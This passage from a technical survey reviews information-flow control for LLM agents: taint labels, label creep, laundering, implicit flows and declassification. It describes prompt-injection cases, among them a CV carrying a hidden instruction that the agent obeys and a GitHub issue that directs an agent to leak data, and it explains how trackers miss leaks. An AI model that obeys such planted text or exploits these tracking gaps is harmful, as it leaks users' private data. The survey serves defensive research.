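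This evidence is indirect for sensitivity labels. Prudentia hides data only if it is untrusted, so a confidential message from a trusted colleague would go straight into the context. The same planning should work for private data, as the reordering of Alex's chores suggests, but the model would have to identify which sources are likely to be private before reading them. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse data but deliberately gave them no option to declassify it. They argue that whether private data may be released depends too much on the situation, and that approving individual calls handles this better.

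### Dropping inputs that the answer doesn't need

An agent that has already read private data can still produce a public answer if it writes the answer again without that data. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a way to decide which inputs to leave out. (This is the more permissive method that the FIDES researchers mentioned but didn't adopt.)

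Suppose an agent searches for the population of New York and finds a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives around 8 million. The join labels any answer "untrusted". The method tries to do better in four steps:

1. The model answers from all the documents.
2. For each more permissive label, the system keeps only the documents that the label allows and measures how likely the model finds the same answer.
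3. If the answer remains nearly as likely, the system accepts the smaller set and tries to reduce it further.
4. The model writes a new answer from the smaller set, and the system returns only that answer, labelled with the permissive label.

The system measures likelihood by perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text unsurprising. It accepts the smaller set if

perplexity with the smaller set − perplexity with all documents ≤ λ

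where λ is a tolerance that the builder chooses. If the answer "8.4 million" has a perplexity of 1.3 with both pages and 1.4 with the trusted page alone, the difference is 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the system drops the untrusted page.

The last step is essential for security. If the system incorrectly estimates a document's influence, even because of a planted instruction, the new answer may be poor, but the model still generates it without access to anything above the answer's label.

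Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, in sizes of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

- On 64 synthetic questions about personal records, each with 14 documents and a separate label for each document, it found exactly the right combinations of documents 86% of the time with both models. Asking the model itself which documents had mattered worked 2% of the time with the small model and 13% with the large one.
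- On questions about pairs of news articles, a less restrictive label was possible in 647 of 3,465 cases. The method found it in 57% of those cases with the small model and 39% with the large one. Of the labels it relaxed, 23% and 19% left out an article that the reference answer needed.
- On 40 hand-written agent conversations, a better label was possible in 20. The method found it in 17 with the small model and 19 with the large one.

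The agent result is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 cases and three-year-old models. Asking the model also worked much better in that test, finding 16 of the 20 labels with the larger model, so current models may have narrowed the gap. The news and agent tests used integrity labels, so only the test on synthetic records resembled reader sets.

Reader sets also require more computation. With two levels, the system needs one comparison and one new answer. When every document has a different, incomparable label, as emails with different recipients may, the number of combinations can double with each document. The synthetic test had 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, though the search usually rules out most without checking them. An attacker can also keep the method from helping by adding distracting text that makes the untrusted documents seem influential.

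The method gives up some protection against implicit flows. Suppose someone asks in public whether the office is open on Friday, and a public calendar lists it as open. If a private email agrees, the calendar alone supports the answer, and the system returns "yes" with a public label. If the email announces an unexpected closure, the original answer is "no". The calendar doesn't support that answer, so it keeps its private label and the runtime blocks it. People who know how the agent works could learn something from the missing answer, because the decision to release the new answer depends on the private email, even though the new answer itself depends only on public documents. FIDES avoids this problem when it hides a variable, because it looks only at the label, not the contents.

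This gap is easy to close when the destination is known in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the system can then skip the search and retrieve only documents the destination allows. For example, to write a comment on a public issue, Alex's agent could call the model with only public messages. The decision to write the comment must also be based only on public data, or it is an implicit flow too.

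### Masking the context before each tool call

Siddiqui and colleagues label answers, but an agent also has to choose tools. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea before every step of a run. A screener picks out the parts of the history that seem relevant to the next step. The runtime joins their labels and masks everything the joined label doesn't cover. The model then chooses its next tool call using only what remains. If the joined label violates the tool's policy, the runtime asks the user whether to proceed. The runtime also joins the label to whatever the tool returns.

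When Alex's agent is about to propose the spelling correction, a good screener would select the documentation and ignore the customer's email. The joined label would be public, the runtime would mask the email, and the agent could propose the correction. When the agent writes to the private team channel, the screener would select the email and the label would be private.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One uses a second language model to identify which parts of the input matter. The other uses a small open model to measure attention, roughly how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and passes those measurements to a small trained network. A mistake by either screener can spoil the work or cause an unnecessary request for approval, but the masking keeps the label valid for the text the model sees.

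RTBAS treats unlabeled parts of the history as public and trusted, so a missing label defeats the masking. Its published pseudocode also passes the unmasked history to the step that writes the reply to the user. This is probably a slip, since the accompanying definitions call for the masked version, but an implementation that copied it would label replies too permissively.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. When attacks were present, it completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent with the judging model, and 3% fewer with the attention screener. Attacks distract the undefended agent, so it is a weak baseline in that comparison. Without attacks, RTBAS completed 10% fewer tasks with the judging model and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. On Slack tasks, which often require the agent to act on content from untrusted websites,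 it completed only 22% and 33%, respectively. The runtime refused suspicious calls outright in these tests, so an agent whose user could approve them would complete more tasks.

These AgentDojo results concern integrity. The researchers also tested sensitivity separately, which the evaluations of FIDES and SPA did not. They wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping, with private data such as card numbers already in the conversation, and compared RTBAS with masking all private data and with asking for approval every time. The published definitions of the two error rates are the wrong way round for the way the results use them. Read as the discussion uses them, and converted to numbers of tasks, the results are:

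| Method | Asked needlessly | Should have asked but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mask all private data | 0 | 19 |
| Ask every time | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS with a judging model | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with the attention screener | 6 | 4 |

An error in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a leak. If the screener wrongly masks a card number, the agent tries to book the flight without it and fails. Most of RTBAS's value comes from asking the user at better moments, since it finished only slightly more tasks than full masking when the user refused every request. In that case, it completed 40% of tasks with the judging model and 43% with the attention screener, compared with 35% when all private data was masked.

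The screeners were less accurate at naming the kinds of private data that a call used. The judging model named exactly the right set for 70% of calls, and the attention screener did so for 57%. The assumption that every call used all the private data was correct for 56.7% of calls, so the attention screener was barely better than no screener on this measure. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, both screeners roughly doubled the cost and time of a run.

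RTBAS has the same gap as Siddiqui's method. The screener reads the private data to decide what to mask, so that decision, and any pause to ask the user, can depend on the data. The label on the model's call still covers everything the model read, but not everything the screener read.

### Measuring influence in bits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for extreme creep, in which every piece of data eventually has every label. The position paper suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with soft ones, which record how much information an output carries about each input. It also suggests measuring what changes when an input is removed, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, or deriving a simpler algorithm from the model's internal workings and tracking labels through that algorithm.

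*GIF*, short for Geometric Information Flow (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), offers a soft measure that estimates how strongly a stretch of the input affects the model's output. A model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF calculates how much tiny changes to the embeddings of one stretch of text, such as a sentence in an email, would change the probabilities of the next output token. If those probabilities would hardly change, little information flows from that sentence to the output.

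GIF expresses the result in bits, using a standard formula for information passing through a noisy channel:

information = ½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ)

A is a matrix that describes how changes in the input affect the output, τ sets the size of the changes, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. In one dimension, A is a single number a, and the formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + τa²). For τ = 1, an input with no effect (a = 0) carries 0 bits, an input with a = 1 carries 0.5 bits, and one with a = 3 carries about 1.7 bits.

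In the paper's main example, an agent screening job applicants reads a CV with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and obeys it. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to that instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. A policy could reject the recommendation because an untrusted part of the CV influenced it most.

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on AgentDojo and two other agent benchmarks, covering prompt injection and privacy leaks. They used six open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, so this is the most recent evidence for any of these remedies. They report that GIF by itself found nearly all the harmful flows. Security requires this, but it is little evidence about creep, because a conservative join finds them all too. Whether GIF limits creep depends on how many harmless flows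 it also flags.

The more relevant result comes from combining GIF with a small language model that judges the flows GIF has flagged. With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, the combination matched or exceeded the F1 score of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, at less than 1/81 of the inference cost. F1 penalises both missed flows and false alarms. GIF can also run on a model up to 200 times smaller than the one it monitors, which would help builders who can't access a commercial model's internals.

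GIF has a proof, checked by the Lean 4 proof assistant, that its measure is an upper bound on the true flow. This local bound covers only very small changes to the embeddings around one particular prompt, under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves. Replacing "approved" with "rejected" in a private memo is a larger change, so the proof doesn't limit how much the output might reveal about which word was there. A bound for a small model also doesn't automatically apply to the larger model it stands in for.

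It is also hard to base a policy on the number of bits. Even the neutral text in the hiring example scored 16 bits, so a builder has to allow some flow or block everything. Yet whether a company has received a takeover offer is a yes-or-no fact, worth at most one bit. The scores measure sensitivity to small changes, not how much of a secret is disclosed, so no threshold can guarantee that a one-bit secret stays private. A runtime would also need to keep a running total for each source, since ten messages that each stay under the threshold could together reveal a lot.

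A policy that releases text because its score is low gives up the central guarantee of taint tracking. The model has read the private email and its output may depend on that email, yet the output is labeled public based only on an estimate. Adding a language model as a judge can improve the estimate, but the judge can also be wrong.

A builder could use the same scores more cautiously. If GIF gives the customer's email a low influence score for Alex's spelling correction, the runtime could remove the email and have the model write the correction again, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. This requires another call to the model, but if the score was wrong, the correction would be worse instead of leaking the email's text.

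## How sensitive data loses its label through low-sensitivity steps

An influence score that is too low can remove the label from a private email, which is one of several forms of laundering. Under the conservative join, a secret can't become public no matter how many times it is summarized, although the word "laundering" suggests that rewriting cleans the data.

The argument needs two conditions. The runtime must label everything the model writes with the join of everything the model has read. Every read, write and tool call must also pass through the runtime, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. Suppose the model then rewrites a private memo n times, reading each version to write the next. If Lₖ is the label of version k, then:

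L₀ ⊑ L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊑ … ⊑ Lₙ

The last version of the memo may share no words with the original, but its label is at least as restrictive. Girrens and Wang rely on this argument for the quarantined model in SPA. The model's output takes on the labels of its inputs and of the branch it runs in, so an attacker can't remove a label by having the model reword the text.

Sensitive data can pass through low-sensitivity steps and lose its label only if there is a gap in how the system assigns or tracks labels. The tracker may compare wording instead of following the data, or it may fail to account for what the agent's choices reveal. Storage may drop the label, or a tool may replace it. Some data never had a high label because it is sensitive only when combined with other data.

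### Trackers that match text

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines semantic laundering with a short formula. If T(t) is the set of restrictions attached to a text t, and φ is a model's summary, paraphrase or translation, laundering occurs when

T(φ(t)) ⊂ T(t)

In the paper's example, a work note contains the name of a confidential project, "Project Titan". One rewrite replaces the name with "flagship project", and another contains only a statement that login security has improved. A tracker that searches for "Titan" finds it only in the original note.

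Only the "flagship project" version is clearly a leak, since a colleague may know which project that is. The final version reveals so little about Titan that "public" might be the right label, although the tracker would have assigned it only by accident. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because the set of restrictions shrinks in both. The definition also requires the meaning to survive, but this condition is in its wording, not in the formula. A conservative join keeps the restriction on all three texts, which prevents the leak but may needlessly restrict the last one.

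How badly text matching fails depends on what models usually do with their inputs. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, studied this in 4,154 Python files from GitHub that call language models. They looked at each point where a program inserts a value into a prompt, such as a user's question or a document. GPT-5.2 supplied plausible values, answered the prompts, and classified how each value related to the answer. This produced 9,083 pairs of a value and an output. The classification has 24 labels, which cover the form of the output (prose, structured data or executable code) and how much of the value survives:

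| Level | What reaches the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The exact wording | "GDP of France" reappears in the answer |
| 3 | The meaning, in other words | A request to fix a login bug becomes one to resolve an authentication issue |
| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| 1 | A single signal | A product review becomes the score 4 |
| 0 | No visible trace | A system prompt leaves nothing in the answer |

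About 85% of the values left some trace. Pairs could receive more than one label, and 45.5% did. The most common label, on 41.2% of pairs, was for key terms that reappear in reorganised text. Paraphrases were labelled on 14.4% of pairs, numbers on 5.8%, summaries on 5.0% and yes-or-no decisions on 3.8%. Keyword matching would therefore find many flows, but it would usually miss those that leave only a number or a "yes".

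On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5.2's labels agreed well with the consensus of two human labellers (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But GPT-5.2 also generated the inputs and outputs, so the percentages are better evidence of how programmers write prompts than of what data running applications handle.

The 15% looks like a chance to limit label creep, since a runtime could drop the labels of inputs that leave no trace. Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea on 353 pairs, each containing an inserted value and a dangerous operation, such as executing code, from the same program. In 110 pairs, an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation.

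| Method | Real flows found (of 110) | False alarms (of 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that everything propagates | 110 | 243 |
| Drop values that leave no trace | 108 | 204 |
| Drop those values, then have Claude Opus 4.6 check the code | 96 | 2 |

The combined method has an F1 score of 0.923, compared with 0.475 for assuming that everything propagates. For finding bugs, the higher score more than makes up for the 14 flows the method missed. In a runtime that protects salaries, those flows would have to count as possible leaks. Two of them came from values that GPT-5.2 had labelled as ignored but that affected the output indirectly.

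A correct finding that an output contains no trace of sensitive data can still mislead, because what the output omits can reveal that data. Suppose a prompt asks for a public project update that mentions a delay only if a private memo reports one. The memo reports no delay, so the update doesn't mention one. A reader who knows the rule then learns from the update that the memo reported no delay.

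### How a branch reveals a secret

Programmers have known about this kind of leak for decades. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, illustrate it with a program that works roughly like this:

```
gotIt = false
if password == "topSecret":
    gotIt = true
publish(gotIt)
```

The program never copies any part of the password into `gotIt`, which only ever receives the constants "true" and "false". Anyone who sees the published value still learns whether the password is "topSecret". The result depends on which tracker watches the program:

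| What the tracker labels as secret | Password is "topSecret" | Password is anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Data copied or computed from the password | Publishes "true" | Publishes "false" |
| Also whatever the program writes inside the branch | Blocks: `gotIt` is secret | Publishes "false" |
| Also whatever the program could have written inside the branch | Blocks | Blocks |

Staicu and colleagues call the flow in the middle column an observable implicit flow, because the program executes an assignment that the tracker can detect. The flow in the last column is a hidden implicit flow, because the program skips the assignment. A tracker that follows only executed steps therefore leaves the label of `gotIt` unchanged. To catch this flow, the tracker must also account for what the other branch would have done. One published example reveals only whether a single guess was right, but a program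 could repeat such branches for each bit and reproduce the whole password without copying any of it.

In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues define the property that taint trackers guarantee if they ignore branches. They call it explicit secrecy, and FIDES enforces it too. A program that publishes 1 if a secret number is zero and 2 otherwise satisfies this property, even though its output reveals whether the number is zero, because neither assignment alone reveals anything about the number. Schoepe and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for a practical tool, but warn that an attacker who writes the code can choose which flows to exploit.

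Clause, Li and Orso observed that most dynamic taint trackers of their time tracked data flow and ignored control flow. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar found taint tracking quite robust for detecting attacks on benign software but limited when the software itself is untrusted.

For ordinary programs, the loss seems tolerable. Staicu and colleagues examined 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. Only five contained hidden implicit flows, and tracking those flows exposed no problem that simpler tracking had missed. Tracking copied data was enough for most programs. Tracking implicit flows increased label creep by more than 40%, and ignoring them reduced the number of operations to track by a factor of 2.5.

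An agent is harder to classify as benign or malicious. Normally it resembles benign software that may leak data by accident, and for that case the JavaScript results are mildly reassuring. After a successful prompt injection, an attacker chooses its actions, which makes it more like malware. Ten of the programs in the study were browser scripts that identify users or sniff their history, and these could be malicious. Following copied data was not enough for some privacy-related browser code, which hints that tracking may work less well on malicious code than on benign code.

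### What a context label catches and misses

A context label treats everything the agent does after a private read as if it were inside a sensitive branch. If an agent reads a private file and publicly posts "done" only when the file mentions a certain client, the post comes from a private context. The runtime can block it even though "done" doesn't appear in the file.

A policy that checks only the labels on a call's arguments misses the leak in the earlier status page example, where the agent refreshes a public page, without passing any arguments, if a private file names a certain client. Costa and colleagues also label the call itself, and a builder can prevent this leak by checking that label too. The agent then can't write anything public after reading private data.

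Under the stricter check, if a single agent reads the private file on every run, the runtime blocks the refresh whatever the file contains. Outsiders never see a refresh, so they can't learn anything about the client from its absence.

The absence of a message becomes a problem when it keeps something else at a low label. Suppose one agent reads Alex's private mail and messages a second agent only if a takeover offer has arrived. The second agent posts a routine update on a public page every evening.

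| | Offer arrived | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Sends a message labelled private | Sends nothing |
| Second agent's context | Rises to private | Stays public |
| Evening update | Blocked | Posted |

Anyone who knows the arrangement and watches the page can tell whether there is an offer. The runtime followed every rule, but on days with no offer, the mail agent made no call that the runtime could have checked or labelled. This is the same hidden implicit flow as in the password program, with a message in place of the assignment.

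The mail agent could instead send a message every evening, with "nothing to report" when there is no offer. The second agent's context would then become private whether or not there was an offer, and the runtime would always block the update. To keep the updates, the builder would have to schedule them before the second agent receives the message, or give them to an agent that never receives messages from the mail agent. A system that writes a complete plan in advance, as SPA does, can find such problems by examining both branches, but an ordinary agent loop has no list of the actions that the model did not choose.

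### Memory and files that drop labels

Complete mediation probably fails most easily in storage. The runtime labels what a tool writes using a list of items the tool may change. If a note-taking tool also updates a search index missing from its list, the index contains private text without a private label. An agent that searches the index the next day starts with a clean context and receives the text as public.

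*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes three ways in which an agent's memory can launder data labelled "untrusted":

- The agent summarises what it has read, and the system treats the summary as the agent's own words.
- A trusted tool repeats the text, and the system gives it the tool's label.
- Several notes that all derive from one source look like independent confirmation of each other.

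The paper is about integrity, but sensitivity labels can be lost just as easily in the first two ways. The system can mistake a summary of a private memo for the agent's own note, and an internal search tool can return the memo's text with the tool's usual label. The closest equivalent of false confirmation would be a rule that treats a fact as public once several public notes repeat it.

The proposed remedy bases the label on the data's origin. A summary gets the least trusted label among its sources, and the code that decides whether an item may trigger an action never reads the item's text. Paraphrasing changes only the text and some links between notes, so it can't change the decision.

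The paper checks this design with TLC, a program that explores the possible states of a formal model. For a defence without this protection, TLC found a three-step path to a consequential action: write untrusted text, paraphrase it, and act on it. With labels tied to origin, an untrusted item could lead to such an action only if at least two independent trusted parties raised its label or the user authorised that particular action. An attacker who can forge an origin label or compromise two of those parties would still succeed. TLC also checks only the model, so it would not detect bugs in the code of a real memory system, such as a forgotten search index.

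### Tools and sub-agents that replace labels

A tool can launder data by attaching a lower label to its output, if the runtime lets a declared label replace the inferred one. Functions that look up missing labels, such as APPA's casts, carry the same risk. Kravchenko and colleagues show that when several sources have no labels, the casts' ceilings (the most permissive labels they may return) together limit the damage from wrong answers. Suppose a report draws only on two unlabelled notes:

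ceiling for the first note = {Alex, Priya, Marco}

ceiling for the second note = {Alex, Priya, Sam}

most permissive label for the report = {Alex, Priya}

Marco and Sam can't receive the report however wrong the casts are.

Labels can also disappear when the receiving system doesn't recognise them. If one company's agent marks a document "restricted-2" and another company's runtime skips unrecognised labels, the document arrives with no restriction. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling information flow between agents, rejects any output with an unrecognised label. It also holds back any risky action connected to that output until the action has registered labels and explicit evidence that it may proceed. When two sources of labels disagree, SafeFlow keeps both sets. This resembles the join and has the same drawback, since one mistaken warning can hold up the work.

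An ELBA parent agent can pass on a sub-agent's sealed answer without reading it, but Zhou and colleagues raise the parent's own label if it opens the answer. If a parent's program pastes the answer into a plain-language instruction for another agent, as the CaMeL orchestrator did, the answer loses its label.

### Data that is sensitive only in combination

Suppose every employee of a company may read three things. The travel calendar shows that the chief executive will be in Lyon on Tuesday, the visitor log shows that lawyers who specialise in mergers came in on Monday, and a page about competitors gives the address of one in Lyon. An agent that combines them in a weekly summary may reveal a secret takeover plan. The runtime calculates:

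join(all staff, all staff, all staff) = all staff

The three labels are correct, and joining identical labels always gives the same label, so no restriction has been lost. A more careful propagation rule wouldn't help, because propagation only passes on restrictions that some input already has.

Unclassified pieces of information can add up to classified information, which intelligence analysts call the mosaic effect. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) defines the agent version by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result is enough to support it, and some combination of two or more results is enough. In an ordinary leak, by contrast, one result already contains the secret, and a label on that result would protect it. The paper also introduces TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 cases that meet the three conditions, and uses it to test six agents.

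Limiting what each agent reveals doesn't solve the problem either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain of agents in which each agent's output Oᵢ may reveal only a limited amount about its own sensitive data Sᵢ:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Here I measures shared information, for example in bits, and εᵢ is the agent's limit. The paper shows that a chain can leak much more than these limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform earlier outputs. In an extreme example, S is a secret yes-or-no answer and R is a fair coin toss. One agent publishes R, and another publishes whether R and S match. Each message alone reveals 0 bits about S, but together they reveal S completely.

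Taint tracking would handle the coin example, because the second message is computed from the secret and would inherit its label. It can't handle the trip to Lyon, where no input is secret.

Some researchers ask agents to notice dangerous combinations. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), several agents each held part of the information needed to infer a private fact. One defence had each agent consider what the person asking might be trying to work out, which reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably less useful for harmless questions. Having the agents consult each other before answering balanced privacy and usefulness better. Both defences depend on the judgement of language models, so neither offers a guarantee comparable to the join's.

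A runtime can enforce a rule about combinations if someone writes it down:

effective label = join(labels of the items, label of each listed combination that they complete)

The company's rule might allow only the board to see executive travel, legal visitors and competitors' addresses together. Each item would then need a label for its subject as well as one for who may read it. Listing combinations of individual documents would be impractical, since 20 documents form more than a million groups of two or more.

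The rule also has to account for information the recipient already has. If the agent posts the travel dates on Monday and the visitor log on Wednesday, in separate runs, neither run's context contains the full combination. The runtime would need a record of what it has sent to each destination, and that record would still omit what people there had learned elsewhere. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, composition is the kind of leak that per-step controls address least.

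### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

Logs offer a way to look for laundering after the fact. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which reads the complete record of an agent's run and tries to find out which sources influenced which sinks. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, and stores labels alongside anything the agent saves so that they survive into later sessions. For each sink call, it then works through these checks:

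1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, and for stretches of copied text.
2. It compares the meaning of the source with that of the call's arguments, using embeddings. For long documents, it does this piece by piece.
3. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral.

The last check addresses implicit flows, but the model only predicts what the agent would have done and reports its own confidence in that prediction. The check also runs only when there is a sink call to examine, so NeuroTaint would miss cases where the agent decided not to act, such as the missing message to the second agent.

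To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, with 20 scenarios on each of 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the 400 scenarios, data from an untrusted source is supposed to influence a sink. In the other 200, a source and a sink may both appear, but there is no real flow between them. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each system's verdict was the majority of five runs. NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. Adding up the published results by type of flow gives:

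| Type of flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: content reaches the sink, perhaps reworded | 130 | 122 (94%) | 86 (66%) |
| Implicit: the source affects which action the agent takes | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |
| Asynchronous: the flow crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 (93%) | 5 (17%) |
| All flows | 200 | 187 (94%) | 108 (54%) |

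Repeated paraphrasing caused most of NeuroTaint's misses. It missed 7 of the 42 flows in which data was rewritten several times. Comparing meanings finds more flows than keyword matching does, but it still misses some.

NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms, compared with the baseline's 106. But it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output merely covered the same topic as the source, while the baseline got five of those right. Similar meaning is evidence of a shared subject, and an agent that regularly writes about a company's finances will produce many texts with similar meanings.

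### Whether the baseline is really FIDES

Cai and colleagues gave both systems the same sources and sinks, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But their baseline looks for known paths between tools, whereas FIDES labels everything the model writes after reading something. A conservative join should catch almost every flow within a single run, even if the model rewords the text. The baseline missed 67 explicit and implicit flows, which suggests that it doesn't apply the join as Costa and colleagues describe.

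Cai and colleagues' treatment of implicit flows is especially doubtful. One of their examples of a case that FIDES misses is a poisoned search result that leads the agent to call a different tool. Under FIDES's published rules, however, a call from a model that has read the search result is untrusted, and the policy for consequential actions blocks it. Their criticism about flows between sessions is fairer, because FIDES's rules for labelling stored data help only if something preserves those labels when the session ends.

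On four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), the baseline flagged none of the 80 scenarios, which looks more like a faulty connection than a weakness of information-flow control. Leaving those frameworks out raises the baseline's F1 score to 0.578 and barely changes NeuroTaint's, which becomes 0.927.

A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 score of 0.667, which is better than the baseline. A faithful conservative join would probably score about the same, because it would find nearly all the real flows but also flag most of the harmless ones. NeuroTaint's F1 score would still be clearly higher. However, the join might be better for a runtime that has to prevent leaks, since NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. The systems' scores were almost identical on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour.

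The comparison therefore supports NeuroTaint as a tool for explaining what happened, but provides little evidence about whether FIDES is secure. Both papers are unrefereed preprints included in the survey by Wang and colleagues, and the same team built NeuroTaint and TaintBench.

FIDES checks a call before the runtime carries it out, whereas NeuroTaint audits the finished run, after the agent has already sent the email. The audit takes about a quarter of a second for each unit of execution. Its report could still help an administrator find a memory store that drops labels. A second model can make such reports easier to act on. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also wrongly dismissed 8 of the 187 real flows.

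The results are harder to interpret for newer agents. NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended flows when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen, so the score doesn't separate flows NeuroTaint missed from flows that never happened.

### Closing the gaps

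Most of the gaps have a known remedy, but each remedy blocks some harmless work or leaves part of the problem unsolved:

| Gap | Design that closes it | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker matches text and misses a paraphrase | Label the model's output with the join of everything it has read | Label creep |
| The agent takes a public action because of private data | Check the label of the call as well as those of its arguments | The agent can take no public action after a private read |
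| The agent omits an action or a message because of private data | Check all branches of a plan in advance, or send a message in every case | Less freedom to react to data; timing can still reveal something |
| Memory, files or a new session drop the label | Store the label with the data and restore it on every read | Copies in storage that the runtime doesn't control |
| A tool lowers the label on its output | Join the declared label with the inferred one | Accurate low labels have no effect until the data's owner approves a release |
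| An agent passes data to another agent in plain instructions | Send data and labels separately from the instructions | Both agents must support the same label format |
| Items with low labels are sensitive together | Add rules for listed combinations and record what each destination has received | Combinations nobody listed, and whatever the recipients already know |

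## Lowering a label on purpose and checking a release

A runtime that closes those gaps will also block some messages that should go out. Priya may want to publish her sales figures on Thursday, and a payroll office may want to publish an average salary. A join never produces a public label from private inputs, so somebody has to lower the label deliberately. Few useful systems can avoid releasing some private information. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of a failed login, which reveals that the password isn't the one the visitor typed.

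### What a release rule has to settle

A release rule has to settle who may lower the label, for which data, for which recipients, and on what evidence. For the average salary, it might look like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may lower the label? | The head of payroll |
| For which data? | The average salary of a department with at least ten people |
| For which recipients? | All staff |
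| On what evidence? | The payroll system's own averaging function produced the number |

The evidence matters because a tool or model can't lower a label just by asserting a lower one. If the model wrote the number, it might report one person's salary as the average, by mistake or on a stranger's instructions.

A system can obey a release rule every time and still give away the secret. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop release up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase, for its logs. The rule doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect all sixteen in four purchases. The payroll rule has a similar weakness. Suppose eleven people earn $50,000 on average, and after one of them leaves, the other ten earn $49,000 on average. Both averages comply with the rule, but together they reveal what the eleventh person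 earned:

11 × $50,000 − 10 × $49,000 = $60,000

The runtime can catch this only if it keeps a record of earlier releases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes making declassification a separate, auditable action. In its example of a research assistant, an email may include confidential content only after an explicit declassification.

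A release should also be narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, ties each release to one actor, one sink, the exact content, and the current versions of the sources and the policy. Each release can be used only once. If the agent rewords the message or someone edits the source file, the old release no longer applies. The runtime can't control what the recipient does with the message after delivery.

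### Robust declassification

Agents read text from strangers, who may try to trigger a release. Declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither what information the system releases nor whether it releases any. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced this property, and Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a short program:

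```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases z, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what it releases. If an attacker can do neither, the release is robust, and someone who interferes with the program learns no more than someone who only watches it. The builder then only has to check that the releases are right when nobody attacks.

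Invariant Labs' attack on the GitHub agent violated both conditions, because the stranger used an issue to tell the agent what to collect and where to post it. The agent had its owner's permission for both actions. Robustness is stricter than a permission check because it also prevents an attacker from influencing somebody who has permission.

In an agent, the integrity label shows whether an attacker may have had such influence. Costa and colleagues point out that a policy can achieve a form of robust declassification by allowing consequential calls only from a trusted context, even if it doesn't check who will read the data. They assume that any release from a trusted context is intentional. This is optimistic, since they note in their threat model that a model can misinterpret the user's intentions even when all its data is trusted. Robustness protects against attackers but not honest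 mistakes, and Myers and colleagues don't present it as a complete test of whether a release is safe.

### Microsoft's policy for a channel message

Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, which looks up a channel's members and subtracts the permitted readers, also applies robust declassification. In Rego, a language for such rules, it works through three steps:

1. If the call comes from a trusted context, allow it.
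2. Otherwise, allow it if nobody is left after the subtraction.
3. If anybody is left, ask a person.

Suppose only Alex and Priya may read the message:

| Context | Channel members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya | Allowed |
| Untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | A person decides whether Marco may see it |
| Trusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | Allowed, and Marco sees it |

The last row can allow an unwanted release even without an attacker. If Alex's company treats email from colleagues as trusted, the agent's context is still trusted after it reads Priya's sales preview and Marco's question. This policy would let the agent post the figures in a channel that Marco can read. The release is robust, but Priya never agreed to it. Microsoft's mailbox example requires a stricter policy, because the agent must not send Marco the figures on its own. A builder could check the readers first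 in every context, and let a trusted call reach new readers only if the user named the destination.

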